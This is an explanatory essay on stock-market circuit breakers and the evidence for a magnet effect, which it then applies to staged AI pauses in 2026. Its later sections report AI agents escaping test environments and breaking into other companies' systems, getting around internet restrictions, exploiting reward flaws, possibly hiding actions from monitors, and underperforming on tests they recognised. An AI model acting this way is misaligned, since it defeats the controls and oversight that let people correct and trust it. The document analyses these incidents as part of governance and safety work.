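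On average, returns stabilised after trading resumed, selling pressure eased, trading costs fell and prices became more informative. Just before the halts, traders tended to avoid aggressive trading. The researchers considered this inconsistent with a magnet effect, in which traders would rush to trade before a halt. They found no significant difference between stocks inside and outside the index, which suggests that index funds had little effect on the results.

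That comparison can't show what the halts did, because trading stopped in both groups of stocks at once. The main results come from comparing the market before and after each halt. The SEC's objection to the MWCB Working Group's evidence applies to them too, because trading usually settles down after the opening even without a halt.

The federation represents the exchanges that run the halts, and its chief executive said the findings showed that US circuit breakers "are designed adequately". This connection doesn't make the results wrong, and the announcement includes an unfavourable finding, that firms supplying liquidity were more reluctant to do so after market-wide halts than after single-stock halts. But researchers have to choose which stocks, minutes and measures to compare, and with only four halts, those choices can change the results substantially.

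*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reached a more mixed conclusion about the same halts. It used a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change around an event with the change in a group or period that the event didn't affect. Immediately after the market reopened, volatility was higher and the gap between bids and offers was wider than they would otherwise have been. But trading volume also rose, and people bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest. The study concluded that the halts helped stabilise the market despite worsening trading conditions at first.

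The extra buying is good evidence for Greenwald and Stein's mechanism, since returning buyers would produce it. The wider gap between bids and offers seems to conflict with the federation's finding that trading costs fell, but both could be true if costs jumped at the reopening and then fell below their earlier level. Either way, trading seems expensive in the first few minutes after a halt.

*The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) covers nine market-wide halts in six countries during March 2020. The researchers fitted a curve to trading before each halt to see whether the market sped up as the halt approached. Returns accelerated substantially and traders began to behave more alike, consistent with a magnet effect. But in most cases trading volume fell and the market became more stable by their measures.

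They also built an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many artificial traders follow set rules, and it closely reproduced these patterns. This shows that the proposed behaviour could have produced them, but different rules might fit nine events just as well.

The studies disagree most clearly about trading volume. Chen and colleagues found that it rises near the trigger, as Jian and colleagues had found in China, while Dong and colleagues found that it usually falls. A rush to sell should raise volume if somebody is buying. But prices can also fall quickly on low volume if buyers withdraw and wait for the halt. Some firms described this behaviour in 1997, and it would fit the federation's finding that traders held back. A magnet effect might therefore come mainly from buyers withdrawing, in which case a lack of aggressive selling is weak evidence against it.

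### Why the effect is hard to measure

The S&P 500 can understate how far the market has fallen in the minutes before a halt. Connault found that on 9 March 2020 the SPY fund was already down 7 percent by about 9:10 a.m., twenty minutes before any halt was possible. The S&P 500 opened down only 3.6 percent, was down 5.6 percent two seconds later, and did not reach a 7 percent decline until 9:34:13. At 9:30:03, only 200 of the 369 S&P 500 stocks listed on the New York Stock Exchange had traded, and the index was still using Friday's closing prices for the rest.

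Most of the index's fall from −3.6 to −7 percent therefore reflected stock prices that had already fallen. Connault estimated that an index with current prices for every stock would have triggered the halt at 9:30:01. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy thought the falls in March 2020 appeared to accelerate towards the threshold. For 9 March at least, testing for this acceleration requires SPY or futures prices, including those from before the opening, instead of the index.

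Even with perfect prices, studying only the days when trading halted can make a fall seem to speed up near the trigger when nobody has reacted to it. Suppose the index moves at random, typically by 0.1 percent a minute, and traders ignore the trigger. If we average only the occasions when the index reaches the trigger, it is about 0.64 percentage points away sixteen minutes beforehand. It covers the first quarter of that distance in seven minutes, the second in five, the third in three and the last in one.

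An index that hovers very close to a trigger usually touches it soon, so if it first reaches the trigger at, say, 12:56, it was probably not hovering just above it at 12:50. Some acceleration before a halt is therefore expected even without a magnet effect, and the acceleration that Dong and colleagues found would have to be larger than that to count as evidence of one. A sample of halts also leaves out the days when the market came close and turned back, such as 11 March 2020 and 4 April 2025.

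One solution is to run the same test on a period without a circuit breaker, using an imaginary trigger, as Jian and colleagues did for China. The United States has had market-wide circuit breakers since 1988, so any period without them is now very old. Researchers could place an imaginary trigger at 7 percent in the years before 2013, when the real one was at 10 percent, but falls that large were rare, and trading has changed a great deal since.

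Many researchers have studied individual stocks or futures because market-wide halts are rare. In *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, Clapham (2018) used 3,271 short interruptions on two European trading venues. That is a much better sample than four market-wide halts, but it may be weak evidence of how people behave when the whole market is about to stop. During a pause in one stock, an investor can still sell other stocks or index futures to reduce risk. Sifat and Mohamad add that many earlier studies used daily prices, which can't show what happens in the final minutes before a halt, and that differences between exchanges' rules make the results hard to generalise.

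The news in March 2020 also changed too quickly for simple comparisons of prices before and after a halt. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates to nearly zero the day before the halt of 16 March, and governments were announcing new restrictions almost daily. If prices settled after a halt, investors may have been responding to the pause, the central bank or other news. A halt may also have helped even if prices kept falling afterward.

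### The dispute between 7 and 10 percent

In August 2016, the SEC's advisory subcommittee wanted to raise Level 1 to 10 percent, partly because of the magnet effect. The subcommittee also wanted to measure the fall with futures and to change the single-stock pauses. Markets Media reported that the changes would eliminate many trading halts.

James Angel, who had opposed lowering the trigger five years earlier, supported the change in Angel (2016), *Comments to the SEC Equity Market Structure Advisory Committee*, provided that the exchanges measured the 10 percent from the day's opening instead of the previous close. If the index closes at 7,000 and opens at 6,600 after bad news overnight, the current Level 1 trigger of 6,510 is only 1.4 percent below the opening. Angel's trigger would be 5,940, which lets the index fall further before trading halts but allows a loss of about 15 percent from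 the previous close.

His version would have avoided the halts in the first minutes of trading in March 2020. But it needs a reliable opening value, and on 9 March the index opened far too high. The subcommittee's plan to use futures would have helped, but a large order in one product could then stop the whole market.

In 2021, the MWCB Working Group rejected the concern about a magnet effect. It argued that prices in March 2020 had settled at levels unrelated to 7 or 13 percent, and that they should not have kept falling after the halt if the trigger had been drawing them towards 7 percent.

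A continued fall after a Level 1 halt doesn't rule out a magnet effect, which concerns the speed of the fall before the trigger, when traders are afraid of being shut out. A Level 1 halt can happen only once a day, so afterwards traders have no reason to hurry towards 7 percent or to stay near it. The market could have accelerated towards 7 percent and then kept falling because the news was terrible.

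The closing prices do help show whether the trigger caused halts that would not otherwise have happened. On the three days when the index closed below Level 1, it probably would have fallen that far anyway, so a magnet effect could at most have brought the halt forward. The exception is 18 March, when the index recovered after the halt. That halt is also the best of the four for studying a magnet effect, because it came hours after the opening and the Working Group's argument about closing prices doesn't apply to it.

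There is even less evidence about the 13 percent halt. The index came close to that level only on 16 March, probably after 3:25 p.m., when a 13 percent decline no longer triggers a halt. That day therefore doesn't show how traders would behave near 13 percent at 2 p.m., when a halt is still possible.

A 10 percent trigger, measured from the previous close, would have halted trading only on 16 March if prices had otherwise taken the same path. Chen told Vereckey that he saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index neared its trigger that month, and that the market would probably have been fine without halts. If so, the higher trigger would have avoided three unnecessary halts.

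A 10 percent trigger would have missed the flash crash of 2010, when the Dow fell about 9 percent and trading in many stocks broke down. The choice between 7 and 10 percent depends largely on whether one worries more about another sudden breakdown or about interrupting a market that is responding to bad news. A strong magnet effect would favour 10 percent, because the index comes near that level less often, but the evidence for such an effect isn't strong enough to settle the choice.

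### Triggers based on volatility

A different trigger might distinguish between these situations better than any fixed percentage. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* (Lera, Sornette and Ulmann, 2019) models a market in which investors estimate the chance of a halt and adjust their trading, which moves the price. As in Chen and colleagues' work, a price trigger makes the market more volatile and draws the price towards the trigger level. These side effects are milder when the halt depends on a set level of volatility instead.

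Under such a rule, an exchange might stop trading when price changes over the last ten minutes are several times their normal size. The flash crash would almost certainly have triggered a halt, but the slide of 18 March 2020 might not have, because it took more than two hours. Traders would also have no fixed price at which to expect a halt. They could still watch volatility rise and try to sell before trading stopped, which would make prices even more volatile. This fits the model's result that the rule reduces the problem without removing it.

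Other proposals base the trigger on signs of missing buyers. Sifat and Mohamad describe a 1992 model by the economist Ananth Madhavan in which the trigger depends on recent volume and the gap between bids and offers. He argued that a large price change may simply reflect news, while a very wide gap suggests a problem with the market. When the gap became too wide, the market in his model would switch to periodic auctions instead of stopping, so people could keep trading and prices would still provide information.

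*Optimal execution and speculation with trade signals* (2023) uses a similar trigger for a single stock, with trading halted when liquidity falls below a minimum. In the model, limiting how scarce liquidity can become also limits volatility. The trigger also simplifies the mathematics, and the paper mainly studies how a trader should act under the rule, so it doesn't test whether the rule would work better than a price trigger.

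A liquidity trigger would suit the original purpose of the halts, which was to deal with markets about to break down. But it would be harder to define than a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500, which anyone can check. Liquidity varies from stock to stock and can disappear harmlessly for a few seconds, so an exchange would have to choose which stocks to include, how far from the best price to look and how long a shortage must last. Traders would also find it harder to predict when the market might stop, and the Brady task force considered a rule known in advance one of the main advantages of planned halts.

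Chen's more modest suggestion to Vereckey was to keep a price trigger but set it according to a market's normal volatility. He thought China, for example, needed wider triggers than the United States. By this standard, Korea's 8 percent trigger was too tight for 2026. An exchange could widen its trigger automatically after a volatile period, but investors who had just been through one would then have the least protection. It could instead base the trigger on long-run average volatility, but Korea's trigger would then have barely changed when volatility suddenly rose.

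The futures market already has short halts that respond to sudden price moves, and recent research suggests that these have drawbacks. Winkelmann and Yao (2026), in *Breaking news*, studied halts in E-mini S&P 500 futures immediately after the release of economic data. They used other observable factors to estimate how far each piece of news should have moved the price, and compared this with the actual move. Prices tended to overshoot, so if the news justified a fall of 1 percent, the future might fall by 1.3 percent.

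An earlier version, *The Impact of Dynamic Circuit Breakers on Efficient Pricing and Price Discovery* (Winkelmann and Yao, 2025), argued that traders treat the halt itself as an extra piece of news. A trader who sees the market stop may conclude that things are worse than the figures indicate. This is plausible, but the halts begin only after unusually sharp moves, so some of the overshooting may have caused the halts instead of resulting from them. These halts are also much shorter than a Level 1 halt, so traders have less chance to realize that they have overreacted.

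## What the market tiers suggest for staged AI pauses

In a staged AI pause, developers stop or restrict their work in steps as AI systems become more capable or more dangerous. Like the market rule, the plan sets thresholds in advance, with stricter measures at higher ones. In 2026, the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic both halted parts of their own work, mostly because something had gone wrong and only once because a model seemed to have reached a threshold.

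### The companies' thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels called High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical for cyberattacks if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. A Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

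These conditions contain no numbers, and OpenAI decides for itself whether a model meets them. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. After further tests, in which Astra broke into a hardened web browser, OpenAI placed the model at Critical on 1 September. It had first treated a released model as High in February.

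Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain a firmer promise to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outran its safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

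Other developers' promises were often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which compared twelve developers before Anthropic's change, scored one policy's commitment to pause development at 25 percent. The developer had promised to "pause development when necessary", but the paper called for precise details of what would trigger a pause and how it would work.

### The halts of 2026

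The table lists four halts that the companies chose and one that the US government imposed. Reinforcement learning, which appears in several rows, trains a model by trial and error and rewards it for success. A training environment is a set of tasks, tools and scoring rules for this training.

| Period | What set it off | Who decided | What stopped | What allowed a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
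| April | Anthropic was building training environments faster than it could check them | Anthropic | All changes to its main training environments, for about a month | A new review process, which every repaired environment had to pass |
| 12 June to 1 July | Someone showed a way around the safeguards on an Anthropic model | US Commerce Department | Access to two Anthropic models | A new filter that blocked the method |
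| July and August | OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems, and Astra then seemed close to Critical | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run, until 28 August | Stronger isolation, monitoring and alignment requirements |
| July and August | Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests | Anthropic | Some security tests; higher-risk training environments, for several weeks | Real-time monitoring and better isolation |
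| September | An OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Confirmation of the repair and further security testing |

The break-in that led to OpenAI's summer pause happened in July. A group of OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, escaped from a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents.

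OpenAI first stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet, then decided case by case which could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported the two-week pause on 18 August. The largest run stayed on hold while the company tested its safeguards on smaller ones. A few smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September, after the largest run had restarted.

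Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similarly gradual restart. By 31 August, most of Anthropic's reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments were still on hold until they could be manually reviewed, and others until a better monitoring tool was ready. During the April freeze, Anthropic had found problems in more than 10 percent of its main environments. Some contained broken tasks, and others let a model earn rewards by cheating.

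News reports gave different causes for the September pause. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) linked it to incidents from the summer that OpenAI had disclosed a few hours earlier. Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026) quotes the company's report, which attributes the pause to an agent that questioned an outside chatbot on 20 September. The company's account is probably the better guide to its reasons.

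Even the length of that pause depends on when one starts counting. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That count starts from 20 September, but OpenAI at first stopped only the affected run and decided on the wider pause later. By contrast, the first market-wide halt of March 2020 began at 9:34:13 a.m. for every US stock.

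### How these halts differ from the market rule

Anyone can check whether the S&P 500 has fallen 7 percent, but on 7 August people outside OpenAI had no similar way to check whether Astra was close to Critical. Because the threshold relied on judgement, however, OpenAI could combine test scores with expert opinion and act before it was sure. The market rule does not allow a precautionary halt when the index has fallen slightly less than 7 percent.

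AI companies have some automatic halts, but these cover single tasks. Anthropic built a classifier, a program that watches for attempts to escape from a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's monitoring system pages its safety, security and research teams about a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

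Fortune (2026) describes this as an automatic pause, although OpenAI's account leaves the last step to people. The procedure still resembles a market halt in that work stops by default when time runs out, so staff who want to continue have to show that it is safe. The companies' larger pauses had no such default and depended on managers deciding to stop.

Each of the five halts affected only one company. In June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The company objected that other public models had comparable capabilities. Stock exchanges avoid this problem by all halting trading at the same time.

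The companies' pauses also had no fixed end. This is reasonable when nobody knows how long a repair will take, but it makes a pause harder for outsiders to follow than a stock market halt, where everyone learns of the reopening at once. OpenAI announced only on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

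Stock exchanges rehearse their halts with trading firms, and while preparing for one test they found two faults in the procedure for reopening after a Level 3 halt. OpenAI and Anthropic tested their defences by having AI agents try to break out, but their accounts of these pauses don't describe rehearsing a pause. A drill could check whether staff can find and stop every running copy of a model, and whether they know who is allowed to give the order.

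AI companies did better than stock exchanges on reviews. Exchanges have six months to report on a halt, and the group that studied the March 2020 halts had no independent members. Perez cites two reports on the Hugging Face incident from 26 August, one by OpenAI and an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. The independent investigation examined the agents' behaviour, not whether the pause was long or broad enough. OpenAI also planned to rewrite its safety rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

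### The case for deciding in advance

The best argument for borrowing from the market rule comes from the Brady task force, which argued in 1988 that markets had already stopped in the crash, but in a disorderly way, so it was better to plan halts in advance. AI developers reached a similar point in 2026. In June, the Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take its model down, according to a news report that Perez cites. The government used an export-control order, which was meant for a different purpose, and published no specific national-security finding. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

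This argument depends only on some stops happening anyway, and OpenAI has said that it will probably have to "hit pause" again. The argument doesn't depend on pauses making AI safe, just as the task force's argument didn't depend on halts stopping prices from falling.

Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system or service. None of the seven fully specifies how to coordinate a stop or when operation may resume. The company frameworks are not binding, and neither is the 2024 Seoul agreement, in which developers promised to hold back dangerous models. The EU can order a company to withdraw a general-purpose model, but Perez found no US law written for AI that lets an official stop a running system.

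### Papers that borrow from financial rules

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) compares AI emergencies with stock market halts. He argues that circuit breakers suit accidents in which AI systems interact too quickly for people to intervene. Disconnecting the systems from each other ends the accident, and operators can restart them after an investigation. If an AI system is working against its operators, he instead recommends a series of deliberate steps, each kept in place until people have verified that the threat is gone. Restarting the system before then would bring back the original danger.

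Gruetzemacher also thinks automatic halts are generally a poor fit for the most severe incidents. His most severe measures include shutting down power supplies, so a false alarm could be catastrophic. The market rule is automatic even at Level 3, but closing the stock market until the next morning does far less harm than cutting off electricity. A staged AI pause could therefore use automatic halts for single runs and leave the largest shutdowns to senior officials, as long as they could act quickly enough.

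*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes tiered circuit breakers for large numbers of AI agents that trade with each other. A sudden increase in transactions, or a group of agents taking over a resource, could set off the first measures, such as higher transaction costs or limits on how often an agent can act. The last step would pause all non-essential activity. Operation could resume once the anomaly had been classified and, if necessary, contained.

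This proposal is probably the closest fit for the market comparison, since the system it covers has its own prices, trading volumes and feedback loops. But it applies to agents already at work, while most plans for an AI pause are about whether to train stronger ones. No sign that the next model will be dangerous appears as quickly as a sudden change in trading, which can reveal trouble within seconds.

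### When a fixed number goes out of date

Some plans base their thresholds on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, because it is easier to measure than danger. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers an international agreement that would set compute thresholds and confine large groups of AI chips to monitored data centres.

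What a fixed compute threshold means can change over time, much as it did for the 250-point trigger when the Dow rose. The table shows what a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would mean if better algorithms cut the computing needed for the same result to one-third of the previous year's amount each year.

| Years after setting the threshold | Operations needed to match a model that was at the threshold at the start | Starting-year equivalent of a model now at the threshold |
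|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1 times the threshold |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3 times |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 9 times |
| 3 | 0.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 27 times |

After two years, a developer could stay just below the threshold and still build a model as capable as one that would have required nine times the threshold number of operations at the start. To cover the same capabilities as before, regulators would have to lower the threshold to about 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

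Meanwhile, more models are passing the EU's threshold because developers are using more computing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites an estimate that the computing used to train top models grew 1.5 billion times in fourteen years, or about 4.5 times a year. At that rate, a developer that now uses a tenth of the threshold would reach it in about 18 months. A fixed threshold becomes too loose for efficient models, and it may also end up covering many ordinary models when it was meant for a few exceptional ones.

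Lowering the threshold by a formula would help, but the formula needs a reliable estimate of progress in algorithms. If we assume a threefold improvement each year, the correction after two years is a factor of nine, but it should be four if the true improvement is twofold and 16 if it is fourfold. The exchanges had an easier task because they measure declines from the previous day's close, which doesn't have to be estimated. The agreement in *The Closing Window* would also restrict research that makes AI more capable in general. This would slow the drift, but research would be much harder to police than chips.

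Tests of capability can also go out of date. Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark for writing attacks, so that test can't measure any further improvement. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the old problems during training, so it built another test from flaws made public more recently. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (2026) measures how long a task a model can complete with a 50 percent success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If a plan had steps at 8, 16 and 32 hours, nobody could reliably tell when a model reached the third.

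In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposes thresholds that move, modeled on the rules that make banks hold more capital when they take more risk. One measure multiplies a model's training compute by its autonomy and its reach, each scored from 0 to 1. A model with 100 units of compute, an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.2 scores 10. If its developer then connects it to many more systems and its reach rises to 0.8, it scores 40 without any new training, and stronger safeguards would apply.

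Mehta scores autonomy and reach relative to the leading systems at the time. This keeps the scale from running out, but it can hide progress by the whole industry. If every developer's models became twice as autonomous, the most autonomous model would still score 1. Mehta partly makes up for this by tightening safeguards when capabilities rise quickly, and immediately after a dangerous test result. For markets, by contrast, Chen suggested wider triggers where prices normally move more.

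### How far apart to place the steps

China's halts were so closely spaced that traders had only minutes to respond between the first and the second. Korea's were spaced much further apart, and its market never reached the second halt in 2026. China's early closure may have mattered as much as the spacing.

For AI, the gap between steps is more useful when measured in months, because developers need time to build safeguards for the next step. If compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year and algorithms kept improving threefold, a leading developer's effective compute would grow almost 14-fold a year. At that rate, developers would have only about ten and a half months between steps set a factor of ten apart, and 21 months between steps set a factor of a hundred apart.

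OpenAI went from its first High model to a possible Critical one in six months. On 18 August, eleven days after its warning about Astra, many tasks involving the model were still on hold because they didn't meet the new security requirements. The company had time to respond partly because it could delay its own work. A better test for a plan with binding steps would be whether developers can finish and check the safeguards for the next level before their models are likely to reach it.

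If the steps are far apart, a model can also become much more dangerous between them without triggering a new restriction, just as the S&P 500 can fall almost 20 percent after 3:25 p.m. without a halt. More frequent tests between steps would reduce this problem without adding pauses.

### A short and cheap first halt

Short halts made it easier for the exchanges to accept lower triggers, and the halts of March 2020 caused little obvious harm to trading. AI developers might also be more willing to stop on weak evidence if the first pause set them back only slightly. Many training runs can stop without losing much work, since developers save copies of a model along the way. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training after a model began to exploit flaws in its reward system, then resumed from a copy saved before the problem began.

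But fifteen minutes is too short to repair anything. OpenAI's summer pause lasted two weeks for most of the training it covered and longer for the largest planned run, and the company said that its new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The first step could instead limit disruption by stopping only one run or one kind of environment, for as long as the repair takes. OpenAI's 30-minute rule already works roughly like this.

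Narrow halts would also give staff regular practice, but if the alarms sounded too often, staff might come to ignore them, which was the complaint about Korea's sidecar. In a related problem at Anthropic, reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed automatic warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. A first step that stops the work before anyone reviews the warning would limit the damage from such mistakes, though it would also interrupt more harmless work.

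### Conditions for a restart

The most useful of the three suggestions comes from how some US exchanges reopen a halted stock. They extend the halt if the auction price falls outside set limits, which then widen. A similar AI rule could set a minimum length for a pause, require a published test at the end, and extend the pause if the developer fails. The test shouldn't loosen as the price limits do, because a security flaw doesn't become more acceptable with time.

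OpenAI did part of this in September, when it announced in advance two conditions for restarting: it would confirm that it had closed the gap, and it would test its systems further. It also said that it would not resume training the model involved. The second condition mattered, because during the tests AI agents escaped from restricted environments and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired before it restarted.

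The conditions didn't say how much testing was enough or who would judge it. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in an earlier review of OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. The suggestion is therefore both to publish a condition and to have someone other than the developer check whether it has been met.

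A public test might tempt a developer to prepare for it instead of fixing the problem. Testers could reduce this risk by publishing the standard and keeping the exact attacks secret. Restarting in stages also helps, as when OpenAI ran smaller experiments before its largest run. Gruetzemacher similarly suggests that systems restarted after an accident run in a limited "safe mode" until the checks are complete.

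### Whether developers would hurry or understate results

Traders may sell faster as a market approaches a halt, though the evidence for this magnet effect is mixed. AI developers might also change their behavior as they approach a visible pause threshold. A company that expects restrictions next month might start a large training run now. It might also keep a run just below a compute limit, or test a model less thoroughly to avoid finding a capability that would force it to stop. These responses are hypothetical, and there is no evidence so far that a laboratory has done any of them because of a pause threshold.

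Mehta argues that fixed thresholds invite this kind of gaming and that moving ones are harder to exploit. He cites research in which AI models deliberately did worse on tests they recognised. Such behaviour would also make a threshold unreliable, but the research is about models and doesn't show that companies hide results.

Understating results is a greater worry for AI than for markets. A trader can't choose the published level of the S&P 500, but an AI developer often designs, runs and interprets its own tests. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for large models, for example, the developer decides whether the risks are acceptable, and may have to withdraw the model if they aren't.

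OpenAI's decision on Astra suggests the opposite, because the company announced a possible Critical rating on preliminary evidence and delayed its own work. But this is only one case, and a company can also benefit from telling customers that its model is unusually powerful. A mandatory pause of several months would be a harder test of its openness.

Researchers could look for this behaviour in the same way as for a magnet effect. If many training runs were reported just below a limit and few just above it, developers would probably be avoiding the limit. Independent tests of models near a threshold could show whether companies' own scores tend to be too low. Both checks would require comparable results from before the threshold existed, which would be easiest to collect before any binding rule takes effect.

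### What a halt leaves unchanged

A company's factories and staff are the same after a 15-minute market halt, and its share price may recover. AI capability, by contrast, accumulates. A pause in training keeps a developer from going further but doesn't make its existing models less capable, and people can usually go on using them.

The market rule also resets each day, measuring declines from the previous day's close. An AI rule that compared each model only with the one before it could miss a long series of small improvements, each below the limit. The thresholds for AI must therefore be set at fixed levels of danger, which are much harder to define than a closing price.

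Measurement is also slower for AI than for markets. The S&P 500 updates every second, but some of the AI incidents came to light only after the damage was done. Anthropic said in its assessment of its own incidents that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Some pauses also make measurement harder. While Anthropic's security tests were on hold, it collected less information about how dangerous its unreleased models were.

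AI agents may also get around a stop, which shares cannot do. Perez studied 1,213 reported incidents of harm from AI and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80 percent of them. Most of the cases where a stop would have been possible but did not exist lacked the legal authority for one, but 30 of the 35 such cases involving agents lacked the technology. These figures are rough because two language models did most of the classification, and their judgements of a system's autonomy were among the least reliable. They still suggest that a legal power to pause agents would not be enough by itself.

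The AI pauses were put to better use than the first market halt of 1997, when most trading firms simply waited. OpenAI spent its September pause looking for weaknesses and found some, including a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. A long pause can be worthwhile if people use it for work they would otherwise have put off.

### Who wants a coordinated pause

In July 2026, 1,293 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In September, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordinating checks as models reach new capabilities. Perez reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day.

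Anthropic wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for this. "Lawful" may refer to competition law, since an agreement between rivals to slow their work could look like a cartel. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause by OpenAI and its rivals at a staff meeting, but that getting all the companies to agree might be difficult.

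Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, sees pacing as giving companies "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not as a fixed delay. This view would favour restart conditions over a halt of set length. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reported her view, warned that nothing guarantees companies will take that time and that market pressure will affect how long they wait.

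President Trump opposes a slowdown. In September he agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, but he said afterwards that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. His argument resembles the old fear that a US trading halt would send business abroad. That fear had little basis for a rare halt of an hour or two, but a company that stops training for months could lose much more ground to competitors.

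US exchanges agreed on common trading halts in 1988, with regulators involved from the start, and raised the triggers ten years later after the SEC threatened to regulate. AI companies face no comparable pressure in the United States. In September, six of them signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which recommends controls and audits but has no provision for stopping a system.

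The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would go further by requiring developers above a certain size to be able to cut off access to a model, suspend a particular use of it or shut it down. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order these measures. The bill defines size partly by compute, so Congress would have to keep the compute threshold up to date. The bill had not become law by early October.
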